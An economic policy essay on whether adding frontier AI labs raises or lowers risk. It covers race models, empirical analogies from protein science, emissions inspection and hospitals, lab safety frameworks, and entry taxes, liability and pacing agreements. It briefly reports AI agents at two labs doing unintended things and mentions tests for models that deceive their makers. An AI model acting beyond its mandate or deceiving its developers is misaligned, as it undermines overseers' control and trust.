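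In the first period, each firm either releases its product or tests it. Releasing the product reveals whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it, and the harm stops after one period. A test detects an unsafe product with probability β and never flags a safe one. If the test finds nothing, the firm can release in the second period. Two firms that release at the same time split the market equally. If one releases first and its product is safe, it keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market after the other releases.

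The technologies may also resemble each other. Choi and colleagues measure this with a correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, the safety of one product has no bearing on the other's, and if it is 1, either both are safe or both are unsafe.

They focus on cases in which an early release loses money on average in its first period. This requires λ to be greater than 1/(1 + L), where L is liability as a multiple of one period's profit. The threshold is 50% if liability equals one period's profit and 5% if it is 19 times that profit. When early release is profitable from the start, the firms would choose it even if they decided together.

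Suppose first that testing is perfect. The firms then learn nothing from an early release that they couldn't learn from a test, and their combined profit is highest if both wait. The table shows one firm's expected profit as a percentage of what a monopolist with a safe product earns in one period. The figures are calculated with the formulas of Choi and colleagues for a case where λ is 55%, L is 1, the first mover keeps 80% of the market and both periods count equally.

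| | Unrelated technologies, rival waits | Unrelated technologies, rival releases early | Identical technologies, rival waits | Identical technologies, rival releases early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 34.9 | 28.8 | 22.5 | 9.0 |
| Firm releases early | 31.0 | 29.9 | 26.0 | 17.5 |

If the technologies are unrelated, each firm does best by copying the other. Both might wait, or both might release early for fear of missing out and end up worse off. If the technologies are identical, releasing early gives each firm a higher expected payoff whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested products, in what Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom, and each expects a payoff of 17.5 instead of the 22.5 it would expect if both waited.

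Similar technology makes the race more likely because it raises the chance that a head start will be useful. An unsafe product leaves the market, so the larger market share from a head start helps only if both products prove safe and the firms have to compete. The chance that both are safe is 20% when the technologies are unrelated and 45% when they are identical. Labs that build their models in similar ways may therefore make fewer independent mistakes but have a stronger reason to rush.

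Imperfect testing can have the opposite effect. Suppose the technologies are identical and tests catch only 75% of unsafe products. A firm can then learn more by letting its rival release first. If there is a 60% chance that the products are unsafe and the first mover keeps 60% of the market, each firm expects a profit of 6.9 when both wait. If one releases early, it expects 4.0 and the firm that watches expects 16.0. Neither firm is willing to go first, even though an early release would raise their combined profit from about 14 to 20.0.

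Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", meaning that two existing firms with products ready release them too late, not that there are too few labs. The delay is too long only when judged by the firms' joint profit. In this example, their formulas imply that if an unsafe product does at least 1.2 times as much damage in a period as a safe one does good, society is better off when both firms wait. If the possible disaster is large enough and the two periods are weighted about equally, neither firm should release early, and a firm's wish to let the other go first is useful.

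In the general case, the result depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. At lower risks, the firms tend to release too early. At somewhat higher risks, each may wait for the other to release first. At very high risks, neither releases early, which is also what they would choose if they decided together. A larger first-mover advantage makes a race more likely. Better testing doesn't always make one less likely, because a firm that trusts its own test more than its rival's experience has no reason to wait, and the rival's early release makes it more eager to release too.

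These results compare two firms deciding separately with the same two firms deciding together. They show that rivalry can change when labs release models, but not what happens when a sixth lab joins five others. If most of the damage comes from having a rival at all, closing one of the five would barely help. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw a harmful product. A developer can't withdraw model weights it has published, so it would learn of the danger too late to act on it.

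### How rivals could make AI safer

Choi and colleagues also see value in a second firm because people learn more from two products than from one. Unless the technologies are identical or testing is perfect, society therefore does better when both firms release early than when only one does. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is unsafe, its test catches half of all unsafe models, and the correlation with its rival's technology is 0.5. If its model passes the test, the chance falls to 11%, which is the only estimate a sole lab would have. If the rival's model then proves safe, the chance falls to 5%, but if the rival's model does harm, it rises to 43%.

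The second release appears to add little harm partly because the two firms in the model share a fixed number of customers, so an extra product exposes nobody new. A real newcomer may bring AI to people who weren't using it. But rivals can also find faults in each other's products before anybody is hurt. Their researchers know how to test AI models, and the firms have a commercial reason to publicise a competitor's faults, though less so if their own models share them.

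Fear of a bad reputation could make rivalry even safer if customers can leave a careless lab for a careful one. In Jensen and colleagues' model, this corresponds to a low or even negative θ. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Labs in such a market have little reason to trade safety for performance, so they stay careful even when they are closely matched.

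Reputation protects best against harms to a lab's own customers, because they can switch to a competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms fall on third parties, such as people shown in sexual images made without their consent. The user who made the images got what they wanted and has no reason to switch. Reputation should therefore do more to prevent unreliable answers than to prevent misuse. The report adds that a lab may lose customers to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing.

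Having several labs also makes it less likely that every customer loses service at once. If every hospital and bank relies on one lab's model, a flaw in that model can stop them all. Choi and colleagues call this danger a single point of failure. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of breaking down in a given year. With one lab, there is a 5% chance that every customer loses service. With three equal labs that fail independently, there is a 14% chance that at least some customers do, but only about a 0.01% chance that all of them do.

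On average, the same number of customers lose service in both cases. But the damage may grow faster than the number affected, because hospitals that still work can take patients from those that don't. If the damage rises with the square of the share of customers affected, having three labs that fail independently reduces the expected damage by 63%. If all three models have the same flaw, there is no reduction. Adding an independent lab raises the risk of disaster if one failure is enough to cause it, but lowers the risk if all the labs would have to fail together.

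A sole lab would also have a great deal of power. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team without rivals would take every precaution, because it would win anyway. The model leaves out what that team might do afterwards. The team could cut off customers it disliked, or demand favours from a government that had come to depend on it. If there were a second lab, the customers and the government could switch to it.

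The danger from concentrated power presumably falls a lot between one lab and two, and much less between five and six, while each new lab adds to the chance of a mistake. As an illustration, suppose that with N labs the expected harm from concentrated power is a/N, and that each lab adds b through its own mistakes. The total is a/N + bN, which is lowest when N is the square root of a/b. If the expected harm from a sole lab's power were nine times what each lab adds through mistakes, three labs would be safest. If it were 25 times, five would be.

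## Evidence on competition and safety

Nobody can compare the same world with five labs and with six, but economists studying other fields have compared people or firms that face strong competition with similar ones that face little. Competition made some careless and others more careful.

### Rushing to be first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that spends longer improving its work risks being second to publish. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the resulting loss of quality using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data.

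They first estimated each protein's potential, meaning the number of citations its structure was likely to attract, given what scientists knew before starting. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. High-potential structures were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

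Hill and Stein adjusted for protein complexity, in case important proteins are harder to work on, and the result barely changed. Quality fell less as potential rose among federally funded groups whose job is to cover a wide variety of proteins and who care less about publishing first. In a separate survey experiment, researchers from several fields worked faster and made fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

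AI labs face a similar problem because a valuable discovery attracts more competitors and leaves each one less time to check its work. In structural biology, the main cost of haste was paying for the same work twice. Improving a poor structure usually takes an entirely new experiment, which costs about $120,000, but other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality this way. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. An AI lab can also fix a faulty model after releasing it, but that doesn't undo harm the model has already done.

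### When customers want leniency

New York State leaves most vehicle emissions tests to private garages and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. They also earn far more from repairs than from tests. An owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the following year, which gives a garage a reason to pass a car that should fail.

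*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars failed, each extra rival led a garage to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when more garages were nearby. The effect was also limited to cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to fake.

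By Bennett and colleagues' estimates, the typical new garage was slightly stricter than an established one, although they concluded that new garages led a race to the bottom. Pass rates at garages in their first year rose about four times as fast with each additional rival as they did at established garages. But where there was no rival nearby, new garages had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower. A new garage was therefore more lenient than an established one only if it had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles, and the average garage had 1.6.

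The effect of an extra rival in New York was small, perhaps because most garages there already had plenty of competition. In Chile, the government decides how many firms can inspect cars in each local market, and about half the markets have only one. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used over 15 million inspections of older cars to study the effect of letting in another firm. The pass rate for emissions tests at existing firms rose by about 5 percentage points from an average of 90%, so they rejected half as many polluting cars. Air pollution nearby rose by about 20%.

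The increase in pass rates was largest where a monopoly gained its first rival, and further rivals made little difference. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, and found almost no effect. Pass rates also began rising at least six months before the new firm opened. Existing firms knew it was coming and were apparently building a reputation for easy passes.

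Users who want an AI model to help with something harmful are like drivers who want a polluting car to pass an emissions test. Both benefit from leniency that harms other people, and both can go to a competitor if they are refused. But most AI users don't want help with anything harmful, whereas almost everyone with a failing car wants it to pass. Labs can also compete on price and ability, so they have less need to compete on leniency.

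If AI labs behaved like Chile's inspection firms, the entry of a second lab would have caused most of the damage from competition, and a sixth lab would add little.

### When carelessness costs the owner

Patients have a direct interest in the safety of the hospitals they choose. In 2006 England's National Health Service began offering every patient a choice of five hospitals and paying hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper found that patients in areas where hospitals could compete more became less likely to die, at no extra cost. They estimated the benefit at 3,354 years of life saved, worth £227 million a year, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* (2011).

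English hospitals and New York garages that tested vehicle emissions both had fixed prices, so they had to compete in other ways. Competition improved hospital care because patients wanted good care, but it made garages more lenient because drivers wanted their cars to pass. The contrast fits the view that rivalry between AI labs protects the labs' customers better than it protects outsiders.

In nuclear power, companies can seek profit but can't win customers by being careless. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the ones that stayed under regulated prices. The reactors that changed hands had fewer fires and unplanned power changes, exposed their workers to less radiation, and produced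 more electricity. Her explanation is that a running reactor is very profitable, so its owner loses a lot of money if a safety problem shuts it down.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect on emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. It therefore seems fairer to conclude that the sales did no measurable harm than that they improved safety. The risk of a catastrophe matters most, but catastrophes are too rare for this method to measure it.

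This is also weak evidence about adding competitors, because the sales changed who owned the reactors and how the owners were paid, but not the number of reactors. Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. A lab whose model helps a criminal may lose very little revenue unless someone forces it to withdraw the model.

She adds that an owner who expects to close a plant soon has less reason to pay for repairs, because the owner has few future profits to protect. Excess entry could put AI labs in a similar position. As more labs enter, each has less profit to lose from an accident, and a lab about to run out of money may have almost none to lose.

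### What labs promise to do about careless rivals

AI companies' safety policies refer to competition. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies that take account of rivals' models when judging the risk from their own: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. For example, a company might lower its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones.

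OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its policy on severe risks. When announcing the current version, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had criticized this clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

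Comparing risks this way makes some sense. Suppose two labs have models that could help criminals. If both models have safeguards, the expected harm is zero. If one lacks them, the harm is 10, and if both lack them, it is 11, because most criminals need only one model. Once a rival has dropped its safeguards, a lab can drop its own and add only 1 to the harm. But the rival can argue that restoring its safeguards would prevent only 1 too. Each lab is right about its own effect, yet together they cause 11 units of avoidable harm. Barahona and colleagues describe a similar trap in Chile, where two inspection firms tend to either both be honest or both cheat.

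OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but perhaps not by much. A lab could keep that promise by being only slightly more protective than a very careless competitor.

### A promise that Anthropic dropped

The clearest recorded case of a lab changing its safety policy for competitive reasons is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. The company originally said it would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released in February. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

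Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also gave a reason that had little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had become dangerous could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

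The old promise was weaker than many people thought because it always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened it to cover any developer about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that version 3.0 lowered none of the safeguards already in place. It did weaken promises about the future, including one to protect Anthropic's models against theft by the most capable states. Anthropic later delayed pre-training a model over safety and security concerns, so it can still pause without having promised to.

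The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and has an appendix on competitors. Two of its commitments could require a delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
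| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

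That gap is more likely to matter when there are more labs. Suppose each competitor with such a model has an 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are careful is 41% with four competitors and 33% with five. An extra lab also makes Anthropic less likely to have a clear lead. So even a newcomer as careful as the others can release Anthropic from a promise to wait.

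The new policy also changes the effect of uncertainty about competitors. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. Under the new one, it starts from weaker commitments and adds to them if competitors are careful or far behind. The two approaches might lead to much the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing, but it admits that it often won't know. In those cases, the extra commitments now don't apply, whereas the old policy favoured keeping the stricter safeguards.

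### Shorter safety reviews

Changes to written policies matter less if labs test their models as carefully as before. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. The race models would predict this, but a shorter review isn't necessarily worse, because OpenAI now uses more automated tests, which can check for the same problems faster than people can.

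The length of a review also doesn't show why it became shorter. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had planned a longer review and cut it after learning that a rival was about to release a model, and stronger still if the skipped tests would have found a fault that later hurt somebody.

### Are newer labs less careful?

If newcomers take less care than established labs, counting labs understates the danger from entry. One way to test this is to compare labs' safety practices with the order in which they entered. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses several labs, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had all published and updated fuller safety frameworks, although these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions.

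Anthropic is a clear counterexample to the idea that newcomers are careless. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, several years after OpenAI and DeepMind started, yet the index credits it with a comparatively detailed framework and solid tests for models that deceive their makers. The index also recommends that Anthropic reverse some of the changes made in version 3.0. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind.

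The evidence on Chinese developers fits the worry better. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for extra precautions. None of the six leading Chinese developers was among them. But those developers differ from the American labs in more than when they entered the market. Most publish open weights, their models are usually some months behind, and they answer to a different government. Any of these differences could explain their absence from the nine.

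The Future of Life Institute's comparison also has limits. Much of the credit it gives labs is for openness, such as publishing the instructions that govern a model's behaviour. A secretive lab could therefore be more careful than it looks, and a lab could publish excellent documents but ignore them under pressure. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and its president has criticised one of the policies the index covers, so other assessors might weigh the same facts differently.

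Bennett and colleagues could compare over 2,000 new garages with thousands of established ones. Even a perfect index wouldn't allow a similar comparison for AI, because there are only five large labs and a single unusual company, such as Anthropic, can change the result.

### Copying good practice

A careful entrant can make other labs safer if they copy its practices. Since Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have also built on these frameworks. Without Anthropic, some of this might have happened later or not at all.

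Labs would probably have adopted some of these safety policies even without Anthropic's entry. Governments pressed companies to publish safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the latest policy updates came as legal deadlines approached. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might also have written a similar policy there. In that case, the benefit came from having these people in the industry rather than from having another lab.

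Bad practice can spread in the same way. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their policies on Anthropic's will treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding the new risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate. However, Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards at similar cost gives it a reason to follow any rival that finds one. An extra lab could therefore be useful even without a particular interest in safety, if it found such a safeguard and let others see it.

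Rivals can also check one another's work. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Most of this benefit comes from having a second lab, and a sixth would add much less.

### More labs, closer races and investors

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had done things that nobody intended. We can't tell from these incidents alone whether competition was to blame. If agents do ten times as many tasks as before and misbehave half as often per task, there are still five times as many incidents. A lab that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that doesn't. And a lab with no competitors could have trained the same faulty agents, since nobody yet knows how to make them fully reliable.

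Where competition does reduce care, the cause may be how close the race is rather than how many labs are in it. The race can become closer without a new entrant, as when Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought Chinese models closer to the frontier. Amazon entered more recently, but its Ergo model was about six months behind the best closed models and probably put less pressure on the leaders. Under Anthropic's policy, a single close rival can be enough to end the company's promise to delay when it leads, but distant rivals would not end it, however many there were.

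Investors can also push a lab to take less care. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that investors won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, and that even a lab founded to make AI safe needs their money to stay at the frontier. A lab without rivals could have impatient investors too, but it would lose less by delaying a release for testing, because its customers would have nowhere else to go.

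Comparing Google and Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic gives a rough way to separate the effects of competition from those of investor pressure. All four face much the same rivals, but Google and Meta depend less on outside investors. If investors were the main problem, Google's and Meta's labs should be noticeably more careful. The Future of Life Institute's praise for Anthropic, which relies heavily on outside money, suggests that investors are not the main problem, although Anthropic's founders may have cared more about safety from the start.

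## Ways to limit, merge or slow entrants

A policy may cut wasted spending but leave the risk of harm unchanged or make it worse. Other policies may make labs safer without saving any money.

### Charging for entry

Mankiw and Whinston suggested a tax on entry, such as a licence fee, which would make a newcomer pay for the margin its rivals lose. The table shows the effect of a one-off tax in the Cournot example, where seven firms enter without a tax but three would be best. Total surplus includes the tax revenue, because the tax only moves money from firms to the government.

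| Tax, as a multiple of the fixed cost | Firms that enter | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.418 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.413 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.359 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

An entry tax equal to the fixed cost achieves almost nine-tenths of the possible gain, so the government doesn't have to get the figure exactly right. But if the tax is much too high, such as eight times the fixed cost, only one firm enters and society is worse off than under free entry.

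To set the tax, a regulator would need to know the fixed cost, the demand and how the firms will compete after they enter. If the firms undercut one another like the Bertrand bakers, the regulator would need to subsidize entry instead, even with the same costs and demand. The tax should also be high for a lab that copies its rivals and low, or even negative, for one that offers something new. But every applicant would claim to offer something new, and the regulator would have to decide before seeing the model.

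The main objection to licences is that they protect the firms that already have them. A fee for newcomers alone would leave the five largest labs in place and might keep out a better sixth. Those labs would also have a reason to lobby for a high fee. In the example, combined profit is highest with only one firm, so a regulator who followed the industry's advice could allow fewer firms than is best.

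The government could address this by charging established labs too, for example with a fee for every frontier training run. Some labs would then leave, but perhaps the wrong ones, since a fee that closed a standalone lab might hardly affect Google. Foreign developers could also keep publishing open-weight models without paying the fee.

### Charging for harm

A tax on expected harm gives careless labs a reason to become safer, while a tax on entry, which is the same for every lab, does not. Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a careless lab has a 5% chance. A yearly tax equal to the expected damage would be $100 million for the careful lab and $500 million for the careless one. If the careless lab could become as careful as its rival for $200 million a year, it would, because its tax would fall by $400 million.

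A tax on harm doesn't correct business stealing, because a perfectly safe copy of an existing lab would owe nothing even if its research wasted billions. A tax on entry reduces danger only if an extra lab would add to it. If the tax keeps out a lab that would have found faults in its rivals' models, it makes everyone less safe.

In practice, nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, cited by Choi and colleagues, found that an ordinary tax on harm falls short because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risks. They proposed separate rules for experiments and public release instead.

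Courts can avoid some of this difficulty by making a lab pay after the damage has happened. Choi and colleagues work out how much. If D is the damage an unsafe product does, L is what the firm has to pay, and C is what customers gain from a safe product for each dollar of the firm's profit, they recommend setting L so that

D/L = 1 + C

The firm then pays the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. Suppose a safe model would earn its lab $1 billion and be worth another $3 billion to customers. The lab keeps a quarter of the benefit, so it should pay a quarter of any damage, or $10 billion if an unsafe model would do $40 billion of damage. If the lab weighs only the immediate gain against the immediate loss, it will release the model when the chance that the model is unsafe is below about 9%, which is also society's break-even point. If the lab had to pay the whole $40 billion,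 it would hold back any model with a risk above 2.4%, and customers would lose some models worth having.

This rule gives the right incentive to a lab without rivals, or to labs that decide together, but it doesn't stop a race. In the earlier example of a race between firms with identical technologies, the model's formulas imply that liability would have to be 31% higher for each firm to prefer waiting regardless of what the other did. Liability that high would also lead firms without rivals to hold back some products that society would want.

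Choi and colleagues would rather shrink the advantage of being first, for example through public support for open-weight models. They would also give academic researchers more computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike. But they doubt that governments can do much to reduce either the first-mover advantage or the similarity between systems, and they think direct regulation such as the EU's AI Act may be necessary. Supporting open-weight models would also increase the number of models that nobody can withdraw after release.

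A lab also can't pay more in damages than it has. If the lab in the example had only $2 billion, it would release a model with any risk up to 33%. So liability restrains new and failing labs least. Governments could require labs to hold insurance or a minimum reserve. That would make entry more expensive, but an insurer would charge a careless lab more than a careful one, while a licence fee would be the same for both. No insurer could cover the worst disasters, though.

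### Merging labs or sharing research

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI kept this promise, the two projects would stop racing each other and could stop repeating each other's experiments. But OpenAI would have to judge whether the rival deserved help just when OpenAI had the most to lose by giving it. Other labs could also keep racing.

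A more ambitious idea is a joint international laboratory. People often compare it to CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries fund together. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

In the illustration of a research race, a joint laboratory with three independent teams would produce a net value of 57.5, compared with 9.8 for the nine labs that entered. If its managers put everything into one approach, the net value would be 40, which is still higher than with nine labs, but the laboratory would have no other method to fall back on if that one failed.

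Firms could share research and still compete for customers. Suppose the seven firms in the Cournot example paid for one joint laboratory, then each sold the resulting model separately and had no other fixed costs. Total surplus would be 0.477, compared with 0.383 under free entry and 0.484 for a planner who controls everything. But the firms could undo much of this gain by having the laboratory charge them a high fee for every request they answered. They would pass the fee on to customers and could reach the monopoly price without discussing prices.

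A single laboratory can both produce important discoveries and hold inventions back, as Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, did. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that AT&T's monopoly profits paid for basic research that a company with rivals might have cut. The laboratory's discoveries led to the semiconductor and the laser. But AT&T kept other inventions, including the answering machine, off the market because it feared they would hurt its business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. A government could put the same licensing condition on a joint AI laboratory from the start, but for powerful models it would also have to decide who could safely receive the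 results.

Licensing would not limit the power of whoever ran the laboratory. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and colleagues at the research group Forethought compared one project in the West with several. One project would end the race among Western labs, but China might speed up in response. It might be easier to protect from spies but might also attract more determined ones. They were unsure about the overall effect but tentatively thought a single project would be worse, because it would concentrate power.

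The estimates of duplicated research also support having several projects. A merger of all five labs would have saved at most about $13 billion in 2025 on the central estimate, even if it had eliminated every repeated experiment. That saving seems too small to justify giving one organisation control of the most capable AI. A merger between two of the five would save less, but customers and governments would still have four labs to choose from.

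### Agreements to slow down

Agreements to slow AI development are mainly meant to reduce danger by giving researchers more time to learn how to control AI. They do little to reduce duplicated research. Alaga and Schuett proposed an early scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. A lab whose model failed tests for dangerous abilities would pause the relevant work and tell the other labs, which would pause too. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions.

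By July 2026 leading figures in the industry thought they might soon need to slow down but that no lab could risk doing so alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in a letter quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

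Two chief executives proposed different ways to oversee model releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American brokers under government supervision. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

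An industry-funded body could be lenient with the companies that pay for it and strict with newcomers. A federal agency would depend less on those companies, though they could still lobby it. Testing also adds to the fixed cost of entry and takes time, and thirty days is about a third of the lead that closed models had over open ones in December. Both plans limit this problem by covering only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so most small developers would be exempt.

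On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow the rate at which models improve so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wanted labs to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, with badges, offices and company laptops. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to help labs coordinate and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments, though he admitted this would be hard with China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace.

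On 30 November Amodei proposed a more specific rule, under which a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own. If a new generation otherwise took six months and the wait delayed the next one by its full length, a 14-day wait would lengthen each generation by 8% and a 90-day wait by almost half. But 90 days is roughly the leaders' whole lead over the best open-weight model, so a law that bound only American labs could let a Chinese developer catch up within a generation or two. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working during the wait and followers learn partly by copying the leaders.

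The agreement that labs have signed requires much less. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

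None of these commitments obliges a lab to slow down. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese developer is among the six. The Accord could still make the signatories more careful if the auditors are independent and publish their findings.

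### Do the labs just want relief from competition?

In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that the labs are afraid of one another. Customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so a lab that has just paid for a new model has to start on the next one before a rival overtakes it. Makers of AI gadgets told him they could change supplier with the click of a mouse. He writes that the only escape is a pact not to compete. That would be illegal, but fear of superintelligence might persuade governments to permit it.

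The economics support part of this. In the earlier example based on Sutton's model, five labs each spent a twenty-fifth of the market's sales on quality and just broke even. If they agreed to halve that spending, all five would make a profit, whether or not AI was dangerous. That profit would attract newcomers. If newcomers had to respect the same limit, the market would have room for seven labs, and total spending would fall by 30% instead of 50%. A pact that limits research but not entry can therefore increase the number of labs.

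Anthropic's high margin over computing costs contradicts Doctorow's other claim, that labs lose money on every new customer. A lab can also want relief from competition and still be right about the danger, so a proposal's terms are better evidence than its author's motives. Giving outside evaluators company laptops costs a lab money and doesn't let it charge more, whereas an agreement to release fewer models could be very profitable.

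Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to how much say Amodei has over the remedy. Anthropic was leading when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position. Karpf's objection is weaker if an elected government sets the pace and applies it to every lab.

American antitrust law makes private agreements between labs risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a defence can't rest on the claim that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would have a similar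 problem. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

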